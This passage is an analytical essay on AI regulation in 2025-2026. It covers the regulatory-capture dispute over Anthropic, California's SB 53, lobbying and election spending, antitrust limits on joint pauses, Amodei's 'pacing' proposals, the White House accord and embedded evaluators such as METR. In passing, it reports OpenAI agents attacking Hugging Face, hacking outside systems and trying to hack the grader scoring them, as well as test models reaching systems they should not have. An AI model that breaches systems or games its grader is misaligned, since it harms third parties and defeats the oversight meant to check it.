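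Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and had backed SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, only because Congress had made no progress. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

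The point about customers applies only to start-ups that build on Claude, such as one making a legal assistant. A start-up that trains its own large model competes with Anthropic, which could profit from a rule that hurt only competitors.

Several people who took sides had interests of their own. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but his firm owned part of the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* made the same charge against Sacks, a venture capitalist making policy for an industry in which he had made much of his fortune. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", but this is one journalist's impression and concerns only their sincerity.

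Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that Sacks had made the accusation repeatedly. That August he broadened it. As Kahn summarises, Sacks claimed that Anthropic was using fear to obtain strict rules that only it could easily meet, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models. Sacks also predicted long queues of models awaiting approval. Amodei answered that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and favoured smaller ones. The argument began over a disclosure law and moved on to whether a government should approve models before release, which could cost developers far more.

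### Who pays for SB 53

Readers can check parts of the charge against Anthropic in public records, but not the company's motives. The records show who drafted or backed a rule and whom it covers. They also give some idea of what compliance costs and whether the backer's rivals bear more of that cost than the backer does.

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and unions, the University of California and dozens of other organisations supported it, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September. Anthropic was the only major AI developer to back the bill. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 followed some of their recommendations.

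Opponents of SB 53 influenced the bill at least as much as Anthropic did. To meet their concerns, legislators dropped mandatory independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed protections for contractors who report dangers. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. If industry influence over the text is a sign of regulatory capture, the charge also applies to the companies that opposed the bill.

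California's SB 53 sorts developers by revenue and by the computing power they use in training (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Has never trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations | None |
| Has trained or begun training such a model, but had revenue of $500 million or less the year before | Publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
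| Has trained or begun training such a model and had revenue above $500 million | All of these, and publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments, and regularly report to the state on risks from models it uses internally |

Amodei therefore slightly overstated the exemption. A company with little revenue still has light duties if it trains a large enough model. Most start-ups use far fewer than 10^26 operations and have no duties.

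Sacks's complaint about start-ups also conflicts with an objection from other critics of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected that SB 53 left out small developers of powerful models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Newsom's experts had also advised against thresholds based on a company's size. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) instead proposes regulating companies that spend a great deal on AI. It argues that training compute is a poor guide to danger, because OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding and probably fell below the usual threshold. Dean Ball joined the Trump White House after co-writing the paper, so the idea of regulating only large developers was not unique to Anthropic.

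Anthropic seems to need few changes to comply. In its letter of support, it told legislators that the law would formalise practices which it and many other frontier companies "already follow", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The endorsement is therefore weak evidence of either sincerity or a plot against rivals, since Anthropic's closest rivals would also need to change little. The companies that would have to change most are large ones that publish less, such as xAI.

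Larger developers can still comply more easily. If the full set of duties cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer just over the threshold, and less than 0.1% for one with revenue of $7 billion, roughly Anthropic's annual rate in October 2025. But the cost is mostly fixed, so in the two-firm example it would help the leader only if it drove the rival out.

Anthropic also warned in its letter that without the law, developers would be tempted to cut back on safety and disclosure in order to compete. A sincere company would worry about that, but so would one that only wanted its rivals to do the safety and disclosure work it was already doing. Either way, the text of SB 53 offers little support for the claim that the law protects Anthropic from start-ups.

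### A federal law that would cost more

Anthropic's next proposal is a harder case. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that disclosure was no longer enough and announced a draft federal law on testing. The Washington Examiner attacked the essay for its comparison with nuclear materials, but Amodei applied that comparison only to possible future systems. For current systems, he wanted regulation similar to that of aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

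Anthropic published this draft itself, but no member of Congress had introduced it as a bill. The essay's summary mentions no exemption by revenue. The compute threshold would determine how many smaller companies had to comply. Sacks was still attacking the threshold in October, when he complained about a limit of 10^25 operations in a bill he attributed to Anthropic (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). California's limit is ten times higher.

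It is less clear who would bear more of the cost. Suppose that testing costs $20 million and delays a release by a month. A leader that would have earned $1 billion from the model in that month loses $1.02 billion, while a newcomer that would have earned $10 million loses $30 million. The leader loses far more money, but the newcomer may be unable to afford its loss. A shortage of testers could also favour the leader, as in Halden's case, but the draft would allow several licensed private testers as well as a government agency.

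The politics of that month make a purely cynical reading harder to sustain. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June and that the company's models became unavailable. The administration had already labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic was proposing to let a hostile government block its products, though with safeguards against political favouritism. But a proposal places almost no burden on the company until Congress acts on it, and few people expected Congress to pass an AI law in 2026. The capture charge is more plausible here than for SB 53, because a company wrote the draft and the costs are large enough that they could keep competitors out, depending on details such as the threshold and the number of testers.

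### What companies spent in Washington

American companies must disclose what they spend lobbying the federal government. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) adds up the filings of 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations. They spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic accounted for about 8% of that. The table adds comparisons from Axios, Fortune (2026) and Raw Story.

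| Company | April–June 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | $7.1 million in January–March, about $900,000 less than a year earlier |
| Alphabet | $5.3 million | $16.62 million in all of 2025, up 12% |
| Microsoft | About $3 million | $10.1 million in all of 2025, down 2% |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | More than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, against $3.1 million in all of 2025 |
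| Nvidia | $1.25 million | No federal lobbyists four years earlier |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Its highest quarterly total so far |

Axios gives lower figures of $3.57 million for Google and $2.69 million for Microsoft. Alphabet files through several subsidiaries, which may explain part of the difference.

These filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but not the positions it took. Meta and Anthropic both lobbied on AI rules, but the forms alone don't show whether either wanted them stricter. The subjects are still informative. Anthropic's included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, as well as defence procurement and AI in health care, two areas where it was presumably looking for business.

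Limits on selling advanced chips to China fit the theory of raising rivals' costs much better than SB 53 does, because they hold back Chinese developers and cost Anthropic nothing directly. Amodei defends them on national security grounds. He also says that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, which a purely commercial supporter of chip controls would not have needed to do.

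### Money for and against regulation

Election spending is easier to interpret because political groups usually announce what they want. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), began in August 2025 with a promised $100 million and the aim of opposing politicians it believed were holding the AI industry back (Fortune (2025)). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $12.5 million, according to Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), and NOTUS reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave the same amount. These four people supplied nearly all of the $50.3 million in its January filing. The group says it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but that figure may include promises or money held by affiliates.

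On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours safety rules. A spokesman told CNBC that the group may use this money only to educate the public, but such a gift can free other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei personally gave $1 million to a related super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)). OpenAI's president and some of its staff were therefore funding opposite sides, so it would be a mistake to treat a company as having a single motive.

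By the end of June, Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million on primary elections and Public First Action about $20 million, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Leading the Future had $31.5 million left. The three super PACs tied to Public First had about $2 million between them, but the nonprofit said it had raised a total of $80 million, so the gap in remaining funds was probably smaller than the super PACs' filings alone would indicate. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unofficial tracker, also lists committees that Meta funds, including one with $45 million and another with $20 million, neither of which had spent anything yet.

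Some of this money was spent against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had helped lead the state's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53. The version that passed the legislature in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then persuaded legislators to weaken the penalties and the reporting duties. Leading the Future supported the weakened law but spent about $8 million opposing Bores's run for Congress, largely because he had wanted a stronger one. Bores lost, and legislators elsewhere may conclude that a strict AI bill can hurt its author politically, though he might have lost anyway.

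### Capture by keeping rules weak

Sacks used "regulatory capture" to describe rules that a company wants. The term applies equally to resisting rules, since a company that blocks or weakens a useful law has shaped regulation to serve itself. The 17 experts in Wei and colleagues' interview study worried mainly about this, fearing that industry influence would leave the United States with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasised some policy goals at the expense of others.

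The experts most often named agenda-setting when asked how companies gain influence. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials consider at all, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Ordinary advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13, and "academic capture", for instance through funding researchers, in 10. Companies' control over information that officials need came up in nine, while influence over the media and officials' deference to people of high status came up in seven each. Lobbying disclosures cover only part of ordinary advocacy and none of the other channels, so a company with a small lobbying budget may still have a great deal of influence.

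The counts measure how many experts thought of a channel, not how much it changes policy. The sample was small and included no developers' staff. The interviews concerned only the United States and predate the large AI super PACs. They are useful for identifying what to look for, but they are poor evidence of how common capture is.

Several later events fit the experts' concern. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order limiting state regulation. An Issue One researcher described the order to Raw Story as "basically delivering to the AI industry what it wants". Trump later appointed Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Andreessen to a White House advisory council. Issue One also says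 Meta tried to insert complete immunity from child safety and privacy claims into a bill meant to protect children online.

OpenAI did not support SB 53 and said after the bill passed that it could "live with it". The Decoder mentions reports that the company had used legal threats to pressure the law's supporters. OpenAI said its legal demands concerned its court battle with Elon Musk.

Opponents of state laws also have public-interest arguments. Fifty different sets of rules could waste money without making anyone safer, and Sacks argues that they would help China overtake the United States. A co-leader of Leading the Future says the group wants a consistent national framework. Anthropic also prefers a federal standard, so in practice the two sides disagree over whether states should wait for one. Wei and colleagues' definition of capture also requires harm to the public, so neither side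 can prove its charge just by showing who would profit.

### When a joint pause looks like a cartel

A developer that wants everyone to slow down might prefer to agree to this with its rivals instead of waiting for a law. In the United States such an agreement could be illegal, because the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as price fixing, without considering justifications. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms.

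*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) considers a scheme in which developers tell one another when a model fails a safety threshold and then all stop similar work until they have reduced the danger. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but a court might easily see it as a cartel-like agreement to limit output.

The two-firm example shows why courts are suspicious. Before any rule, the price was 50 and the firms earned 900 and 400. If both agreed to sell 10% less, the price would rise to 55 and they would earn 945 and 450, while buyers would lose 237.5. Two companies with no interest in safety would have reason to make that agreement and call it a precaution. A joint pause in training could also benefit them, because each would save the cost of its next model without falling behind the other.

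Fear of antitrust law may already discourage useful cooperation on safety. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale, and Felstead (2025) suggests in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that antitrust worries may be the reason. Felstead also reports that Anthropic had asked regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of safety cooperation were lawful. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first, which could raise the same problem. Stopping alone would be lawful, but assistance requires the other project's consent and so might count as an agreement between competitors.

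Felstead describes several remedies. Congress could extend a law that gives joint research projects more lenient antitrust treatment to cover agreements to restrict output, which it now excludes. The restrictions would have to be demonstrably linked to reducing a risk, limited in time and open to review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats. This would protect warnings about dangerous models but not a pause. Without new legislation, the antitrust agencies could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, or companies could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

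Critics say these exemptions would benefit the largest companies. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion column, accuses developers of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they can "form a cartel". The market for frontier models may be prone to monopoly, as Felstead acknowledges, and an agreement among the leading companies could make that worse. Time limits and outside review would help, but the reviewers would depend on the companies for evidence that a model was dangerous enough to justify stopping. Felstead's narrower proposals, such as sharing information about accidents, pose less of this risk because they don't require anyone to sell less.

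Lobbying for a law is legally safer for AI companies than agreeing among themselves to slow down. American courts have long allowed competitors to lobby together for legislation, even if it would hurt other firms. A developer that sincerely wants a general slowdown therefore has a legal reason to lobby for one, but it will then look much like a company that wants the government to slow its rivals.

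## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked every frontier developer, including Anthropic, to improve its models more slowly. Over the next twelve weeks, rivals replied, President Trump obtained a joint pledge, outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI proposed its own plan. The same few companies made most of these commitments, often in similar words, but some commitments required much greater sacrifices than others.

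### Three steps, one of them a promise

Amodei gave two reasons for the change of mind. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

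Amodei used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they were, while training and technical progress continued. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps.

| Step | Who has to act | What it required of Anthropic in September |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators: each developer gives outside assessors continuing, employee-like access | Anthropic alone at first, though Amodei asked governments to make competitors do the same | To let the evaluators in |
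| Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Rivals, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way | Nothing until others agreed |
| Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones | States | Nothing |

Anthropic promised to let people monitor it, but all its limits on speed depended on coordination with others, so it made no promise to slow down alone. This is consistent with the company's argument against stopping alone, but a company that wanted credit for restraint while giving up little would also write this.

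### What rivals and Washington said

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical essay in Tech Policy Press (Karpf, 2026), reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called it a rare moment of agreement between the major laboratories, but noted that other forces were still pushing them to accelerate. Agreeing with an essay requires no change in conduct, and within weeks, on 29 September, OpenAI was launching products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

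Trump had dismissed calls for regulation, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Republicans in Congress had followed his lead. Amodei's later proposals also met a "chilly" reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a post for the conservative magazine National Review. However, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January.

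### Would a slowdown freeze the leader's position?

Karpf pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. A general slowdown might preserve its lead, and Amodei lent some support to this criticism when he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

A slowdown protects a leader's advantage when its rival is improving faster. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on some scale of ability and its rival's scores 80, and that the leader is improving by 10 points a year and the rival by 20. After a year, the lead would shrink from 20 points to 10. A rule that limited both to 5 points a year would keep the lead at 20, so the leader should want the rule. If the leader were instead improving by 20 points a year and the rival by 10, the lead would grow to 30 without the rule but stay at 20 with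 it.

The accusation is harder to sustain if Amodei is right about recursive self-improvement. When AI does much of the work of building AI, the company with the best model should tend to pull away, so a speed limit would take something valuable from Anthropic. The accusation is stronger if self-improvement matters less than Amodei thinks, or if rivals can easily copy the leader's methods. How much Anthropic would sacrifice under the proposal therefore depends on a technical question that outsiders can't yet settle.

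Amodei's change of position since 2023 is also consistent with either account. When campaigners called for a pause that year, he thought it made little sense, and OpenAI was well ahead of Anthropic. By September 2026, Anthropic was ahead. Amodei says the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of capable agents, so pausing to study them would have been like investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a good reason, but Anthropic took the lead over the same three years in which the models became worth studying, so the timing can't show which change mattered to him.

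### The share sale

Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best pitch to investors. Investors might prefer a company that expects to spend less, and an agreed slowdown would let Anthropic do so without falling behind.

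*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus, which leaked in late September, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is poor evidence of sincerity because shareholders can sue over risks that a company hid from them, so Anthropic's lawyers would probably have wanted it there whatever Amodei believed.

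The sale went ahead on 19 November and was the largest on record, as the Associated Press (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Eleven days later Amodei published a second essay, which asked for more than the first. If the September essay had been only a way to sell shares, he had little reason to return to the subject once Anthropic had the money. Proposing a legal limit on how fast Anthropic's product may improve is also an unlikely way to support the share price, which Amodei still had reason to care about.

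Altman said OpenAI would put off its own share sale, as Karpf had wanted Anthropic to do, until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. With that money available and losses growing, OpenAI may have had financial reasons to wait.

### The view from Beijing

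The Chinese government has more reason than any other interested party to read the plan as an attempt to hold China back. In September, Amodei described the global step as coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), restated it as working with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls" on chips.

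Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and credits export controls with defending their advantage in computing power. It describes the present task as a decision "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". A Chinese official who reads both texts would conclude that Anthropic wants China to accept limits on its AI while it is behind, and to remain short of chips. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds.

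Amodei could reply that the lead makes slowing down possible, because no American company would dare to wait if Chinese developers were level with American ones. Amodei also holds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and someone who believes that and also fears accidents would support both export controls and pacing. The proposals for embedded evaluators and democratic coordination also fit poorly with the containment reading, since they would slow American companies and leave Chinese ones free to catch up. Someone interested only in holding China back would be unlikely to propose them.

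Chip controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors today, whereas pacing would hurt Anthropic later, if at all. Beijing would have learned much more about Anthropic's intentions from an offer to relax some controls in return for a slowdown that inspectors could verify, but Amodei ruled that out.

American companies also disagree about this. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the second essay, Parekh (2026) notes that Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had disagreed about China all year. Nvidia makes the chips, so it has a stake in the dispute, as Anthropic does.

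### A critic who believes Amodei

Karpf's essay is the most useful of the criticisms because it does not depend on calling Amodei a liar. Unlike most of the public argument, it separates whether Amodei is sincere from whether the proposals benefit Anthropic. Karpf objects that every proposal does benefit Anthropic, that Anthropic can revise them when they become inconvenient, and that the government would impose on everyone the tests and audits that Anthropic already has. Karpf would prefer the Federal Trade Commission to hold companies liable for the harm they do.

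The September essay asked governments to impose evaluators on all frontier companies, and Stanton reports that the November essay warned against letting big technology companies regulate themselves. Karpf's claim that Amodei thinks we should trust the industry to regulate itself therefore goes too far. The point about existing practice is sounder, because Anthropic already has outside assessors and a law requiring them would require less change from it than from a company that has none.

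Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators will work. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf expects evaluators without government backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. Pay is part of the problem because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. A poorly paid evaluator will eventually apply for one, and well-paid evaluators will need a source of funding.

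### The accord of 29 September

Seventeen days after the first essay, Trump gathered the heads of the largest companies at the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. The one-page accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

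- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
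- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The design is sensible. The clause on hacking was also awkward for half of the signatories, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models got into systems they should not have reached. The board committee might matter most, because if OpenAI's executives did ignore warnings from their own staff, another internal team would not have helped much unless it could report to someone above them.

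The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for companies that ignore the accord, and Mascellino adds that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Amodei called it "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu took to mean that Sacks thought the job was done.

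That difference matters because the accord could pre-empt a law. In the environmental experiments, joint pledges weakened support for strict rules the most, and almost the whole American frontier industry signed this one-page accord together, five weeks before an election in which voters were worried about AI. The accord also does not bind the firms, and in Maxwell and colleagues' model a pledge must be binding for the public to benefit. But it is hard to blame the companies alone. Trump wanted self-regulation and organised the ceremony, and at least one signatory kept asking for a law. Refusing to sign would have annoyed the president without sparing a company any obligation, so the six signatures are weak evidence of what any signatory intended.

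Outsiders will at least be able to check whether each company meets the White House's 31 December deadline for hiring an outside auditor.

### Evaluators at the next desk

Embedded evaluation is the part of the plan that people can already examine. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, said that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing it. For Anthropic, the minimum works out to $200 million a year, less than 0.5% of its annual revenue at the mid-2026 rate, and the stated expectation does not bind either company to spend the money. Anthropic admitted that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

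On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The company also said that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it assesses or depend on it financially. METR meets that condition better than Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six are working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment.

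METR published its first large study from this access on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Because this work started a month before Amodei's essay, Anthropic was partly promising something it had already begun. The promise therefore required less new action from Anthropic, but it is also harder to dismiss as empty.

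METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but was quite uncertain about both figures. The finding supports the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. It was also slightly embarrassing for Anthropic. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

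METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove "any non-public information", and that it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. EconoTimes describes a narrower right to redact certain sensitive findings. METR kept the right to say when material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

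That explanation would suit either a company worried about a dangerous race or one guarding its trade secrets, and Anthropic may well be both. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to ask about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the United Kingdom and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not share the unredacted report or the omitted information with the committee, and conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The public can check that METR reached its conclusions freely, but has to take most of the reasoning on trust. Letting a second evaluator or a government institute see the missing evidence in confidence would help, and need not reveal anything to competitors.

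OpenAI followed in mid-November 2026, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Outside auditor under the accord | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Left to each company | Employee-like | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Who reads the findings | A committee of the company's board | The public, and Anthropic cannot veto publication | The public, though OpenAI can ask for a delay |
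| What the company can remove | Not specified | Any non-public information, in the November study | Confidential information |

OpenAI has more assessors and Anthropic gives one of its assessors broader access, but neither arrangement has the force of law. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who wrote that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". This is a fair description of the legal position, although removing METR now would be very public. METR has so far been willing to criticize Anthropic. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

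### Five principles and a speed limit

In the essay of 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Parekh describes the plan as a federal floor that states could build on. This counts against the cynical interpretation that Amodei's company wanted a mild national law to displace stricter state ones, since a company with that aim would have asked for a ceiling on state rules.

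The speed limit is the newest idea and the one most likely to put Anthropic at a disadvantage. White says it would keep humans involved as AI develops further AI, and Parekh reports that Anthropic already uses a 14-day version internally. Amodei presented such measures as first steps that Anthropic hoped to formalise over time. By December, Anthropic had gone some way beyond letting people watch and had begun to restrict itself without waiting for rivals.

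The rule doesn't slow Anthropic if its researchers would have spent two weeks checking a new system anyway. But it could slow the company a lot if they would otherwise have let the system start on its successor the same afternoon, particularly since Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before. METR is in a position to find out which is true, and whether Anthropic lets it publish the answer would be informative.

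### Which number to limit

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). Before exceeding each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

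A limit of this kind affects the leader and its rivals differently from a speed limit. In the earlier example, the leader is at 100 and the rival at 80. If neither may go above 105 until it has proved its safeguards, the leader soon has to stop and wait, while the rival can improve at full speed until it catches up. Under a speed limit, the leader would have kept its 20-point lead. Anthropic was ahead in late 2026 and proposed a speed limit, while OpenAI was behind and proposed a series of gates, so each company asked for the rule that suited its position. Both may also have been sincere, since people tend to notice the dangers they encounter in their own work. Anthropic had measured its own acceleration, and OpenAI had lost control of a model that turned out more capable than expected.

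Any such limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. If these probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for three words in a row, their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. A model that always split its probability equally among four words, one of them correct, would also have a perplexity of 4.

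Perplexity is easy to calculate, tends to fall smoothly as models improve, and does not depend on anyone's choice of exam questions. But the companies would have to agree on how to split the text into pieces as well as on which text to use, because perplexity is measured per piece. If one developer's software splits a sentence into three pieces and another's splits it into six, and both models give the whole sentence a probability of 1/64, the first model's perplexity is 4 and the second's is 2.

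Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the question, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. That last objection concerns safety as well as competition, because training that relies more on scores could encourage more behaviour like that in the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI's agents tried to hack the grader scoring them.

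Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, because better algorithms had done more than extra computing power to improve them. A regulatory threshold of 10^26, like California's, would therefore miss most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. The threshold of 10^25 that Sacks attacked might burden smaller companies, but a similar one may be necessary to cover Anthropic.

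The choice of measure can determine which company a limit burdens. Suppose Halden and a rival have models that do equally well on practical tasks. Halden used clever algorithms to train its model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and the model reached a perplexity of 5. The rival used 2 × 10^26 operations, a large share of them on reinforcement learning, and its model reached 6 on the same text. A compute limit of 10^26 operations would stop only the rival, while a rule against perplexity below 5.5 would stop only Halden. Each company could therefore prefer the limit that only the other would break, without lying about safety.

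Scores on practical tests are not a neutral basis for limiting AI development. METR estimated that Anthropic had nearly doubled its rate of improvement, using Anthropic's version of a public index of test results. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times the earlier rate. One possible reason is that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than other developers do. If so, a limit based on test scores would most restrict companies that train for the tests, and they could avoid it by training for them less.

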